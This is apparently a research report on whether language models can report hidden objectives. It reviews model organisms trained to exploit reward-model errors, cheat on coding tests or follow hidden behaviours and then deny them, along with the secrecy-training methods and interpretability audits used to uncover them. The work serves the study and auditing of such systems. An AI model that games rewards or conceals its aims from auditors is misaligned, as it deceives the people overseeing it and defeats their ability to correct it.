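| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
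| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the invented bugs, removing the vectors reduced the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all the improvement depended on them. For hidden instructions, removing the vectors raised the trained model's deception from 0.05 to 0.23, but the original model also became more deceptive. The trained model's advantage therefore fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of it remained.

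This is good evidence that content a model learns to express can affect what it does unasked. But the argument about objectives depends on the converse, that a model can express whatever affects its behaviour. Someone who learns to recite a rule may start to follow it and still be unable to recite many other rules they follow.

### Dispositions that no training example described

A more direct test is to train a disposition into a model through examples that never describe it, then ask the model about it. Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) and found that models could describe what they had learned. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). One model learned to choose risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to play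 Make Me Say, a game in which it tries to get a person to say a certain word without using the word or revealing the game.

The researchers then asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" They changed the models' weights as little as possible, using a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. If $x$ is the input to the adapted part of the layer, the adapter changes its output by

$$\Delta h=\alpha\,(A\cdot x)\,B,$$

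where $\alpha$ is a constant and training adjusts the vectors $A$ and $B$. The input determines the size of the change and its sign, but the change always lies along $B$. This was enough for the gambling model to describe its disposition correctly in all its answers and the coding model in 85%. The game-playing models named or described their word in 66% of answers when it was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring". Adding a single fixed vector to the activations of the original models worked about as well.

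Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for the unmodified models. A rough substitute is how vectors from one experiment performed on the other. Vectors from the gambling experiment produced "correct" descriptions of insecure code in 18 to 22% of answers, and vectors from the coding experiment did no better on gambling. The models' self-descriptions were correct much more often than that.

All the adapter's effects on what a model did and what it said about itself came from changes along one direction. We would expect this if action and report draw on the same representation. But pushing a model towards the concept of risk could also make it choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, even if it represents nothing about itself. Asking the model the same question about its user would help separate these explanations.

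Make Me Say is the closest of the three to an objective, because the model has to steer many different conversations towards one outcome. But some of the questions make the task too easy. One lists ten words including "ring", and another says that the user has just said "Ring" and asks how the model feels. The more convincing questions ask for a definition of the word the model is trying to get the user to say, without hinting at it.

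The directions for risky gambles and insecure code were almost perpendicular. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude from this that self-awareness is specific to each domain, but two dispositions with different content should have different directions even if a single mechanism reports both, just as "France" and "spider" do. The result does mean that finding the direction for one disposition won't help a researcher detect another disposition.

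Earlier work suggests that models' descriptions of themselves can contain information that an outsider could not learn from their behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and their predictions changed when the researchers changed their behaviour. However, these models had been trained to predict themselves, and predicting an action does not require knowing its purpose.

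Models do much worse at describing behaviour that appears only in narrow circumstances. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, attribute this finding to earlier work by Wang and colleagues. Kutsyk and Zieliński studied versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes but not to other recipes. They assume that a direction in the activations encodes such a behaviour, but see no reason why that direction should affect the answer to a general question about the model. The model tends to answer such questions with stock claims that it is helpful and harmless.

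They therefore trained add-on weights that keep the direction active while the model describes itself. With these weights, the models gave some correct reports of each of the seven hidden behaviours tested. With a random direction instead, they gave none. Success with the add-on weights doesn't show that the original model could have reported the behaviour, but it fits a simple explanation of why the gambler and the poisoner differ. A fixed vector for risk is active when someone asks about risk, while the poisoning direction may be inactive unless the conversation involves fish.

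A question that mentions fish might therefore succeed where a general one fails. Success would still meet this report's definition of "could report", because the question doesn't give away the poisoning. Auditors would need to check the answer against the model's behaviour. Kutsyk and Zieliński also tested the introspection adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained on many models. Its rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, and where it failed, it confidently described the wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time.

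### Standing aims may work differently from facts

The two-hop experiments leave a gap in the argument. We can write an agent that pursues an objective as one that chooses the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_o P(o\mid a,x)\,U(o).$$

Here $x$ stands for the facts of the situation, $P(o\mid a,x)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is how highly the objective ranks that outcome. To behave flexibly, a model has to handle many different facts $x$, so it makes sense for it to represent them in a format that many computations can read. But if $U$ never changes, training can build it into the weights of the computation that compares outcomes, and no other computation has to read it.

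When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", they changed the input to a computation that looks up how many legs an animal has. The experiment doesn't show that the lookup procedure is in the J-space. An objective fixed by training could resemble that procedure, or Claude's method of addition, more than it resembles "spider". The model might then report the results of applying the objective but not the objective itself.

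Some of the lens readings look like such results. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, words such as "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared in Claude's lens before the user had finished the message. For an ordinary dose of 1,000 mg, the words were "safe" and "safely". The model may also represent the aim of protecting users, but it can make these judgments about a dose without doing so.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, such as putting low food prices ahead of animal welfare. The word "BUT" became prominent in the lens, although in 88% of cases the model went on to defend the option. "BUT" suggests a conflict with a preference without identifying the preference.

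Efficiency is still a reason to expect models to represent some standing aims explicitly. If many computations use the same objective, writing it once in a shared format takes less machinery than building it into each of them. The reward-pleasing model may be an example, since "reward" appeared in its lens even when the question was about multiplication. But this argument doesn't establish that an objective has to take this form.

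Many habits can together produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of one objective. Our customer-service model might have learned separately to avoid discussing prices, offer discounts and ask unhappy customers to wait. These habits keep people subscribed, but the model need not represent that outcome anywhere. To test for an objective, researchers could tell the model that customers who accept a discount usually cancel sooner. A model that pursues subscriptions should stop offering discounts, while one with only the habits would continue. The reward-pleasing model exploited errors outside its training, which suggests that it has an objective. But this doesn't show whether it would abandon a familiar behaviour that had stopped working.

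An objective that a model first pursued by explicit reasoning could become harder to report as training makes the behaviour more automatic. Claude breaks lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might also bypass the J-space if training reinforced it enough. They can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

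### The objectives the argument covers

The argument works best for objectives that change with the situation, such as a goal the user has just set, a strategy chosen from several, or an intermediate step towards a larger goal. Training can't build all of these into the weights in advance, so the model has to represent them as content that other computations can use. The rhyme and the choice between repeating and switching are small examples. In both, the representation that guided the model was in the format it uses for reports.

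The argument gives some reason to think that a model could report an objective fixed by training if the model pursues the objective by varied means and the objective is active when someone asks about it. Make Me Say is the best example so far. The support is weak if the objective is active only in rare circumstances or is built into how the model compares outcomes. In the latter case, the customer-service model might be able to report that it plans to delay a cancellation until next month, but not that it ranks every outcome by whether the customer stays. The argument gives no support if the apparent objective is a collection of habits.

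## What do models trained to hide an objective show?

Researchers rarely know what objectives an ordinary model has, so they can't check whether its answers about its goals are true. They can get around this by training a "model organism", a model that pursues an objective they choose and denies having it. The best-documented example is the reward-pleasing version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and how it was trained affects what researchers can conclude from its denials and from readings of its internal states.

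### How Anthropic built the reward-pleasing model

Anthropic's researchers invented a world in which an Oxford study had discovered the 52 errors in reward models across the AI industry. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on 522,670 documents set in this world, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, which another Claude model had written. The training raised the average probability that Haiku assigned to the correct answer on multiple-choice questions about the documents from 42% to 90%.

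The next stage taught the model to act on 47 of the errors. The researchers told the document-trained model to maximise its score and to plan each answer in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instruction and the plan, and trained the model on the answers alone. According to the documents, one of the 47 errors is that reward models give very low scores to answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training, which gave the model a reason to keep quiet about such flaws.

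In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting the 47 errors and penalised it heavily for mentioning anything to do with reward-model errors. In a quarter of the prompts, they tried to extract a confession, for instance by telling the model it had taken a truth serum.

| Stage | Exploits the 47 trained errors | Exploits the 5 held-out errors | Discusses reward-model errors under hostile questioning |
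|---|---|---|---|
| Original Haiku | 23% | 17% | not given |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% | 42% |
| After training on example answers | 33% | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% | 3% |

The exploitation rates have margins of 2 to 4 points. The rates don't start at zero because the original model sometimes does the same things, such as putting chocolate in a recipe.

The held-out errors are the main evidence for an objective. Neither of the later stages rewarded the model for exploiting these errors, such as by ending a poem with an extra rhyme about the task, yet after those stages it exploited them more than twice as often as it had after training on the documents. Versions trained without the documents exploited them much less.

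But the held-out errors did appear in the documents, so the model could have learned to do whatever the documents list. The researchers therefore tested errors it had never read about. They gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with blocks of code, and asked it about a different article, on solar panels. The trained model sometimes included a needless block of code in its answer. It adopted such preferences more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to people such as mathematicians or academic reviewers. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reports that this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. The effect is modest, but a model that had only memorised a list would show no difference.

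### What the early admissions prove

Before the secrecy training, the model often talked about reward-model errors when questioned, and it also used them to explain its own behavior. When Anthropic's researchers asked why it sometimes named Python variables in an unusual style, it correctly attributed the style to reward models in 23% of its answers. It may be that the model could already report its objective and that the secrecy training taught it to withhold it.

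However, the model that had only read the documents discussed the errors about as often (42%) as the model that had learned to exploit them (39%). The document-trained model exploited the errors no more than the original Haiku did, within the margins of error, so it had little or no such objective to report. But it had read many documents explaining that AI models behave oddly because of reward-model errors, and it could apply that explanation to itself. The later model could do the same, so its admissions, though true, may have come from what it had read about AI models rather than from whatever now guided its behaviour.

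The secrecy training therefore clearly suppressed something the model could say, namely that reward models make these errors and AI models exploit them. It is less clear that the model could ever report the objective itself.

The background story for the documents includes a fictional study of this problem. In the study, models never mention reward models when asked to explain themselves, partly because they don't know why they behave as they do and partly because graders punish such answers. A model trained on this story could have learned both explanations, lack of access and concealment, so we can't use its own remarks to determine which is right.

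### What the audit found

Anthropic then had four teams investigate the model without telling them its objective. Three teams received the weights and a sample of the training data, in which about 1 text in 10,000 came from the fictional world.

On the first team, one researcher needed only 90 minutes, using the SAE features that were active on the sentence about "potentially concerning behaviors". The second team started from the model's odd habits. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly added something like a film recommendation, examined similar features, and then gave the model a list of the habits the team had noticed. When the model processed that list, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model bias.

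The third team had agreed not to use SAEs. It had the model continue hundreds of mock private notes and noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. It was about to search the training data for those terms when it found the documents by searching for a recurring fictional name. The fourth team had no access to the weights or the data, and failed after more than 70 hours.

All three successful teams succeeded by finding the documents. The contest therefore mainly measured how well SAE features and prompts lead to incriminating text, which a real audit might not have. Once the teams knew about the fictional errors, they could ask the model to list them. The model would describe the Oxford study and all 52 errors to anyone who asked about the study by name, but it did not disclose the connection between that study and its own behaviour.

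A result from after the contest is more informative about the model. Anthropic's researchers checked which of the SAE's million features were active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, across 100 ordinary questions. 83 features were active more than 90% of the time, and two of these, active on 96% and 91% of the markers, were about reward-model bias. A search for similar text could not have produced this result, because the marker has nothing to do with reward models.

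The evidence that the model uses these features is more mixed. Changing them strongly affects whether the model writes "chocolate" in a recipe, but often in the opposite direction to the one expected. For some of the errors, strengthening a reward-model-bias feature made the corresponding behaviour less likely, and the researchers did not yet understand why. These features affect the behaviour, but "reward models like this" is at best an incomplete description of what they encode.

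### When the same weights mention reward models

The secrecy training covered only what the model says as the Assistant, so Anthropic's researchers tried having it write other kinds of text without changing its weights.

| What the model wrote | Samples that revealed the reward-model errors |
|---|---|
| The Assistant's replies to questions about its goals and behaviour | 0.2% |
| The user's side of the same conversations | 1.2% |
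| Anything, from an empty prompt | 2.4% |
| The rest of a plain sentence about the assistant's strange behaviour | 11.4% |

The empty prompt contains no question and no mention of an assistant, so its 2.4% presumably consists of fragments resembling the training documents. The 1.2% from simulated users is no higher than this baseline. The plain sentences did much better, but one of them mentioned an assistant that puts chocolate in recipes, which is what the training documents are about. A model could complete that sentence by continuing what it had learned from those documents.

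The mock private notes are the best evidence that the model could state its objective. With one such opening, 11% of replies mentioned reward models or training on human feedback, and another 16% described specific habits the model had learned. In one reply, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the model planned to avoid the subject of reward models and talk about animals, explaining, "I'm more likely to receive a high rating from the reward model." This is a first-person statement of the objective, and the prompt did not give the objective away, so the model could report it by the definition used here.

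The statement still might not depend on the objective. The researchers had accidentally left scratchpads in 44 of about 70,000 training examples, so the model had seen a few plans of this kind, although they think other names for the scratchpad would have worked as well. There is also no comparison with the model that had only read the documents. If that model continued the notes in the same way, they would reflect what it had read rather than an objective it was pursuing.

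### A replication that never confesses

Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents. They replaced the later stages with preference training, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. For the secrecy stage, they produced the preferred answers by instructing the model to lie about its quirks, then trained it to give such answers without the instruction.

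Before that stage, a user asked the model why it had written a probability both as a percentage and as odds. It answered that the habit came from errors in the reward models used to train it and was common among AI models, and it cited the Oxford study. After that stage, it answered that it simply found odds a helpful way to express probabilities. The first answer is correct, but it also summarizes the documents, so it is ambiguous in the same way as Haiku's admissions.

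After the secrecy stage, confessions fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret, when the questioner wrote the start of the reply, and when the model wrote as the user or completed plain sentences about the assistant. Haiku may therefore have leaked because Anthropic trained it only briefly to keep quiet. A prompt's success on one model organism is weak evidence that a similar prompt would work on a model better trained in secrecy.

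It is also less certain that the Llama model has an objective. It exploited held-out errors from the documents, but in the news-article test it favoured reward models' preferences only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. It may have learned to exploit the listed errors more than to please graders.

Anthropic had trained its SAEs on data that included the documents, which could have created features for them. The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an existing SAE for the original Llama. They found a feature that was active when the model quoted a country's population, wrote "31.0 days", recommended films or urged users to vote, and also when it read the documents' descriptions of the errors. In the original Llama, however, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry, machine learning and other technical subjects, which could explain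 why it was active on needless numbers but hardly why it was active on films and voting. The model seems to have linked its various habits to the documents, but nobody would have labelled this feature "wants to please reward models" without already knowing the model's objective.

### Two words at the start of every answer

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found "reward" and "bias" in the J-lens at the start of the original Haiku model's replies to neutral prompts, such as the multiplication question, and to questions about itself. The words appeared most often when a prompt, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, gave the model an error to exploit. They never appeared in the comparison model, and the older logit lens did not show them in the reward-pleasing model.

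The lens readings agree with the two SAE features that were active on nearly every assistant marker. Content that appears in the lens is usually in a format the model can put into words, and here it appears just before the model replies, where it could affect the answer. Together with the model's training to deny the objective, this evidence suggests that the model is more likely to be concealing the objective than to lack access to it.

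The evidence at least favours the view that the model is concealing something. The two words may reflect an aim of pleasing reward models, mere knowledge about them, or a rule against mentioning the subject. The last stage of training penalised the model heavily for bringing up reward-model errors, and a model may have to represent a forbidden topic to avoid it.

Another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments makes this last possibility more plausible. They told Claude not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. In nearly every trial, the concept reached the top five words in the lens. So "reward" and "bias" might appear in the reward-pleasing model more because of its secrecy training than because of its objective. Applying the lens to the checkpoint from just before the secrecy training would help test this. If the two words already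 appeared there, the ban on mentioning them could not be what caused them to appear.

Gurnee and colleagues describe their comparison model only as trained without the implanted objective. To separate the effect of the objective from the effect of knowledge from the documents, they would need a comparison model that was trained on the documents but had not learned to exploit the errors.

### Deception words before any reinforcement learning

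Gurnee and colleagues did have such a checkpoint for a second model organism. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained this model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, and then by reinforcement learning on real coding environments. It learned to cheat on many tasks and became misaligned in other ways that nobody had trained. A final round of safety training made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working on code as an agent.

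Gurnee and colleagues gave four versions of this model 40 ordinary coding requests. Half asked for code the user needed, without mentioning tests, and half showed a test the code had to pass. They then counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten words in the lens.

One request was for a function that checks credit card numbers. The researchers made the reply begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. It showed "code", "request" and "prompt" for a baseline with neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning, and "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" for the other three versions. The pattern held across both kinds of coding request and disappeared in all versions when the prompt was unrelated to code.

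The model that had read the documents, but had not yet had any reinforcement learning, already showed much of the effect. Reinforcement learning strengthened it, and safety training partly weakened it. We can express the problem this raises with Bayes' rule. If $O$ means that the model has the bad objective and $R$ is the lens reading, then

$$\frac{P(O\mid R)}{P(\neg O\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid O)}{P(R\mid \neg O)}\times\frac{P(O)}{P(\neg O)}.$$

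The reading is strong evidence only if $P(R\mid\neg O)$, the probability of getting it from a model without the objective, is small. Comparing the model with a clean baseline makes this probability look small, because the baseline never shows the words. But a model that an auditor suspects has usually been exposed to text about the behaviour in question. If exposure to text about cheating can make "fraud" appear in the lens, $P(R\mid\neg O)$ is large for such a model, and the word's presence should hardly change the auditor's mind. The strength of the signal may still be informative, since it rose as training made the model worse and fell as training made it better.

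The document-trained checkpoint might also have begun to acquire the disposition itself, since training on documents can change what a model does as well as what it knows. When Anthropic's researchers trained an earlier version of the reward-pleasing model on the documents without a special marker at the start of each one, it began to exploit the errors more often. The early signal could therefore come from the text of the documents or from the beginnings of an intention to cheat, and we cannot tell which from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the method as a screening tool for misalignment added by training, which seems right because false alarms are acceptable in screening if someone follows them up.

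This second case also doesn't directly test denial, because Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens output with ordinary coding answers and did not ask the model about its aims. The words in that output show that the model encoded something it left out of its reply, but most people who ask for a credit card checker wouldn't expect the reply to discuss fraud.

### Secrets that no training text stated

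The biggest objection to using these two models as evidence is that their training documents described the behaviour in words. A model that learns about an aim from sentences is likely to store it in a form it can put into words. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the documents probably made their model more inclined to talk about its objective, and that a real model's objective may never appear in its training text. If so, the fact that "reward" was easy to find in the lens is weak evidence about objectives that a model acquires from reward alone.

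Cywiński and colleagues built models that avoid part of this problem. They trained one on answers that suited a woman, or a man, but never stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it. Another gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appears in its training data. A third follows an instruction encoded in its prompt and refuses to reveal what the instruction says.

When the researchers wrote the start of the reply, another model could identify the gender or the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. A model can therefore put into words a fact that its training only implied. But gender is a concept with an ordinary name, and the model may have needed only to apply it to the user. The result may not extend to an objective that a model works out during training, because that objective might have no name.

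The secret word was harder to extract because training had strongly suppressed the English word. The researchers' attacks succeeded more often when they also asked for the word in another language. The model could report the concept, but training had blocked one way of expressing it. An auditor who had asked only in English might have concluded that the model lacked access to its secret.

The internal readings were less successful than the completed replies. A model asked directly can refuse without using its secret, and Cywiński and colleagues found the secret represented in only a fraction of such replies. The clear signals of "female" during a denial come from examples they selected for clarity. A model whose denial shows no trace of the secret may still have access to it, because the denial may be a stock refusal and the model could still use the secret in its next answer.

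Readings of the secret-word model worked much better in an earlier draft. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to their training data, so much of which was about the secret that the model's activations were constantly biased towards it. When they added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one, the advantage shrank. The same artefact might explain why "reward" appears in the lens when Haiku multiplies 17 by 23. Intensive training on one subject can make a representation active on every prompt, so that it looks like a standing aim.

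### Descriptions compared with demonstrations

The most direct evidence on whether descriptions matter comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group of researchers. They used two methods to train Llama 3.3 70B to show each of 14 hidden behaviours. They trained one set of models on 40,000 documents reporting that a fictional AI called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour in tests. They trained the other set on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant behaved that way, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

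They then trained all the models against confessing, again in two ways. The milder method used cleaned-up replies to questions that had previously drawn a confession. The stricter one also penalised the original confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

Before the secrecy training, models of both types often confessed. Afterwards they confessed much less, but the models that had read descriptions still did so more readily than those that had only seen demonstrations. This supports a moderate version of the objection, that descriptions make a behaviour easier to report, though a model can sometimes report one without them.

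The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of descriptions on self-knowledge. During questioning, every model's system prompt identified it as PRISM-4. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 could answer a question about itself by recalling them, as it would recall facts about anything else. The models that learned from demonstrations had no such documents to recall, so their confessions are better evidence that a model can report what it has learned to do.

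Sheshadri and colleagues also tested how well an AI investigator could identify each behaviour with different tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The easiest models to investigate had been trained on documents describing their behaviour and then given the milder secrecy training. On these models, adding a tool that reads or changes activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Such tools made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations, and after the stricter secrecy training they made the investigator slightly worse on both types of model. The best tool overall had the model complete many plain texts. It found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, after either kind of secrecy training, but helped much less on models trained on demonstrations. Activation tools and plain-text completion both seem to work best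 when there is a written description to recover.

Some models criticise AI regulation when a user discusses specific legislation. For one of them, the investigator identified this behaviour through ordinary chat in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about regulation and criticism of government raised this to 8, because they suggested what to ask about. But the features indicated only the topic, so the investigator still had to question the model to learn which side it took.

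In another case, the model praised the work of Anthropic's researchers regardless of its quality, and none of the internal tools helped. Most of these tools were run on 50 general questions, which may never have triggered a behaviour that depends on who the user is. A tool that had the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the simulated users kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

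AuditBench also shows why auditors need to check a model's confessions. One tool added a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations. The models then often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Few of the 14 behaviours are objectives in the sense used here. Flattering the user or becoming steadily more cheerful is a habit. Trying to make users emotionally attached is closer to an objective, since a model would have to steer different conversations towards the same result. Sheshadri and colleagues don't test whether their models would change tactics if their usual ones stopped working.

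Even the models that learned from demonstrations were imitating conversations written by a Claude model whose instructions described the behaviour. Those instructions were not in the training data, but the examples came from a system that could state what it was doing, and they may be unusually clear illustrations of a concept that has a name. None of these experiments isolates the case of a model that discovers by trial and error which actions earn reward, without examples from such a system. The closest is the coding model, in which reinforcement learning strengthened the deception words, but that model had already been trained on text about cheating.

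## Which tests separate withheld knowledge from missing access?

A model that conceals an objective and a model that lacks access to it can give identical denials, so collecting more denials won't tell them apart. Researchers have to examine the computation from the activation that encodes the objective to the answer, and they usually have to alter it.

### What each explanation predicts

A crude formula shows where the two explanations differ. Let $z$ be how strongly a model encodes an objective, and let $s$ be the score of an answer that names the objective, relative to the score of a denial. Then

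$$s = a\,z - k,$$

where $a$ is how much the encoded objective raises the score when someone asks about the model's goals, and $k$ is how strongly the model favours denial whatever it encodes. Missing access means that $a$ is zero. Concealment means that $a$ is positive but $k$ is larger than $az$, so the content pushes towards a true report and something else outweighs it.

In a control model without the objective, $z$ is zero. A concealing model's score therefore exceeds the control's by $az$, while a model that lacks access scores the same as the control. But when $k$ is large, all three models deny having the objective, so the gap doesn't show in their answers. Researchers can look for the gap inside the model, or change $z$, $a$ or $k$ and see how the answers change.

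| Test | If the model conceals | If the model lacks access | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the activations while the model answers a question about its goals | The objective appears in a reportable form | It stays out of that form, though a probe may find it | The question may have put the words there, or a stock denial may never have called the objective up |
| Swap the objective for another | The score of naming the new objective rises, and any true report changes to match | Behaviour may change, but statements about goals don't | The swap may supply the new word, or miss the copy that the answer uses |
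| Clamp the reportable part | Any true reports stop | There are no true reports to stop | A clamp in the last layers blocks the word by every route |
| Weaken a suspected suppressing component | True reports become common | They stay as rare as in the control | The model may now admit to anything, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong component |

### Reading the activations when the question comes

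Content may enter the J-space only when a question requires it, as the line width did. Researchers therefore need to read the activations while the model takes in the question and begins its answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes such a reading from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent told the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The agent returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these results and reported research progress it had made up.

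While the model read the fabricated results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The user then asked whether the model had seen those results, and at the question mark the lens showed "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure". The model had evidently recognised the results as suspicious and represented this in a format it normally uses for reports, but had left it out of its first answer. The second set of words is harder to interpret. It suggests that the model was considering whether to be candid, but it doesn't show what the model might disclose, and the researchers did not test whether removing those words changed the next answer.

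The "BUT" experiment by Gurnee and colleagues has better controls. They made Claude Sonnet 4.5 begin a reply by picking an option it had rejected. The model argued for the imposed option in 88% of cases, even though "BUT" appeared in the lens. It stopped in another 11%, and in the one remaining case it backtracked only to say that it had no preferences. When the imposed start instead contained a factual error or gave another person an implausible preference, the model corrected itself or stopped nearly every time, and it argued for the error in only 3% of cases.

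The comparison shows that the model can object after a bad start, so its failure to object to the violated preference was not a general inability to change course. It had also stated the preference earlier, when the researchers asked for it, so the preference was available to report and the model left it out. The role of "BUT" remains uncertain. Because the researchers neither removed nor strengthened it, it might be an objection that the model suppresses or a by-product of noticing a conflict. The missing test is to strengthen "BUT" and see whether the model states its earlier preference more often than it does after an equally strong push towards an unrelated word.

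A reading taken at the question can pick up content from the question itself. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept in the prompt usually put it in the J-space while the model copied an unrelated sentence, and that telling the model to concentrate on the concept added only a little. If an auditor asks "Are you trying to please reward models?", the word "reward" may appear in the lens of any model. The auditor should ask a question that doesn't name the objective and put the same question to a control model.

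Another of their experiments suggests also checking for changes outside the J-space. They showed a model some JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" rose by several standard deviations in the lens. They also used a probe that distinguished real Python from other code, after removing the probe's J-space component. The instruction moved this probe by no more than about one standard deviation, while real examples of the properties they tested moved such probes by three to six. So an instruction can put a word into the J-space without changing what else the model encodes about the text. If "reward" appears in the J-space after a leading question, but nothing outside the J-space differs from the control, the question probably put it there.

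An empty reading is just as ambiguous. When models were told not to think about a concept, it appeared in the J-space about as often as when it was merely mentioned. When they were told that the concept was irrelevant to the task, it appeared much less often than after a mention, in every model tested. In terms of the formula, a model may be able to lower $a$ as well as raise $k$. A model that had learned to treat its objective as irrelevant to questions about itself might keep the objective out of the J-space, and its activations at the question would then look like those of a model with missing access.

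### Swapping the content and clamping it

Reading an objective from a model's internal state shows that it is present at the right moment, but only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on it. If the model denies having any objective, swapping the represented objective for another may leave the denial unchanged, whether the model is withholding knowledge or lacks access to it. Researchers should therefore look at the probabilities of the answers the model didn't give. If the model is withholding knowledge, the swap should make it more likely to name the new objective and less likely to name the old one, even if both probabilities remain small.

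Swapping one represented concept for another is more informative when the model has already revealed something about its objective. The reward-pleasing model sometimes continued a mock private note by saying which answer would earn a high rating from the reward model. Researchers could swap the representation of "reward" for that of another concept, such as "safety", while the model writes the note. If the model then explains its choices in terms of safety, the original explanation depended on the representation. If it still mentions the reward model, the explanation may have come from elsewhere, such as memorised training documents.

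But a lens vector raises the probability of its own word by construction, so the word "safety" in the note would prove little. The researchers could instead ask a question whose answer follows from the objective without naming it, such as who would be most pleased by a reply. Gurnee and colleagues used a similar approach when they asked for the first letter of a line's length. The researchers should also make the same swap in a control model to measure how much of the change the swap produces by itself.

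Ferrara shows how much difference such controls can make. When he kept the injected emotion active throughout the report, models given high doses began to name pain. Under the same injection, he also asked them to judge the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. They named pain about as often for the passage as for themselves, with a difference of at most 2.2 percentage points. The injection was affecting all their judgements about emotion. Without the neutral passage, their answers about themselves would have looked like reports of an internal state.

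The control didn't cancel every effect. In 6 of 20 combinations for sadness and fear, the models named the injected emotion more often for themselves than for the passage, by 2 to 30 points. This is some evidence that self-reports depend on the internal state for those emotions, though not for pain. Ferrara also found that an unmodified model could recognise the emotion from what the injected models had written. A model that can see its own earlier answers could do the same, so a correct self-report may not require access to the internal state.

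Clamping also tests whether a model's reports depend on the reportable part of a representation. Researchers hold that part at the value it has in a control run, then repeat the prompt that produced a true report. If the reports stop, they depended on that part. The clamp should cover only the middle layers. Researchers should also clamp an unrelated concept equally hard as a comparison, since any large disturbance might interrupt delicate writing such as a private note.

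None of this can prove that a model lacks access, but one pattern of results would come close. In that pattern, swapping the objective reliably changes what the model does but never what it says about its goals, however the question is put, and the same method does change what it says about other content of a similar kind. Bogdan and Lindsey's work on the prior-entity slot found roughly this pattern. Changing the slot altered some of the model's answers but not its answers to direct questions, while changing the ordinary copy of the trait altered those too. The last comparison is essential because it shows that the method could have detected a route from the slot to the direct answers if there had been one.

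### Weakening whatever holds the report back

If a model conceals its objective, some part of it must make denial more likely, and weakening that part should produce true reports. Models seem to have such components even when nobody has trained them to keep a particular secret. Ferrara cites work by Macar and colleagues, who asked models whether someone had injected a concept into them. The researchers found "gate" features that produce "no" by default and "evidence" features that turn the gates off when the model detects something. These features emerge from preference training, which teaches a model to produce the answers people prefer.

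Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B denied that concepts had been injected, although the logit lens showed signs that it had detected them. These signs grew weaker in the final layers. The content seems to have nearly reached verbal form before something diverted the answer. In the smaller Llama and Qwen models, Ferrara added his pain direction at the token where the model was about to report, but this did not make "pain" the answer at any of the seven depths he tried. Because the two results come from different models, the difference may lie in the models or in the content.

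Researchers have to find a suppressing component before they can weaken it, and it may not be where the model chooses its words. The experiment with croissants and the Louvre located part of one. Avoiding the implied word depended on that word's lens vector in the earlier readable layers, roughly 38% to 54% of the way through the model, while naming it depended on later layers, from about 75% to 92%. When Gurnee and colleagues made an equally strong change to another concept in the same category, the model failed to avoid the word only slightly more often.

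To avoid saying "France", then, the model has to represent France early enough to steer away from it. Similarly, if an auditor deletes an objective's representation from the earlier layers and the model becomes more likely to name that objective, the deleted copy was probably suppressing it. This test may not work for an objective fixed in the weights, though. Claude could still work out "France" from the passage after the deletion, but such an objective appears in no passage, so deleting the early copy might remove the only source a report could use. A model trained to deny an objective might also do so without representing it, because it can learn to answer all questions about its goals with the same sentence.

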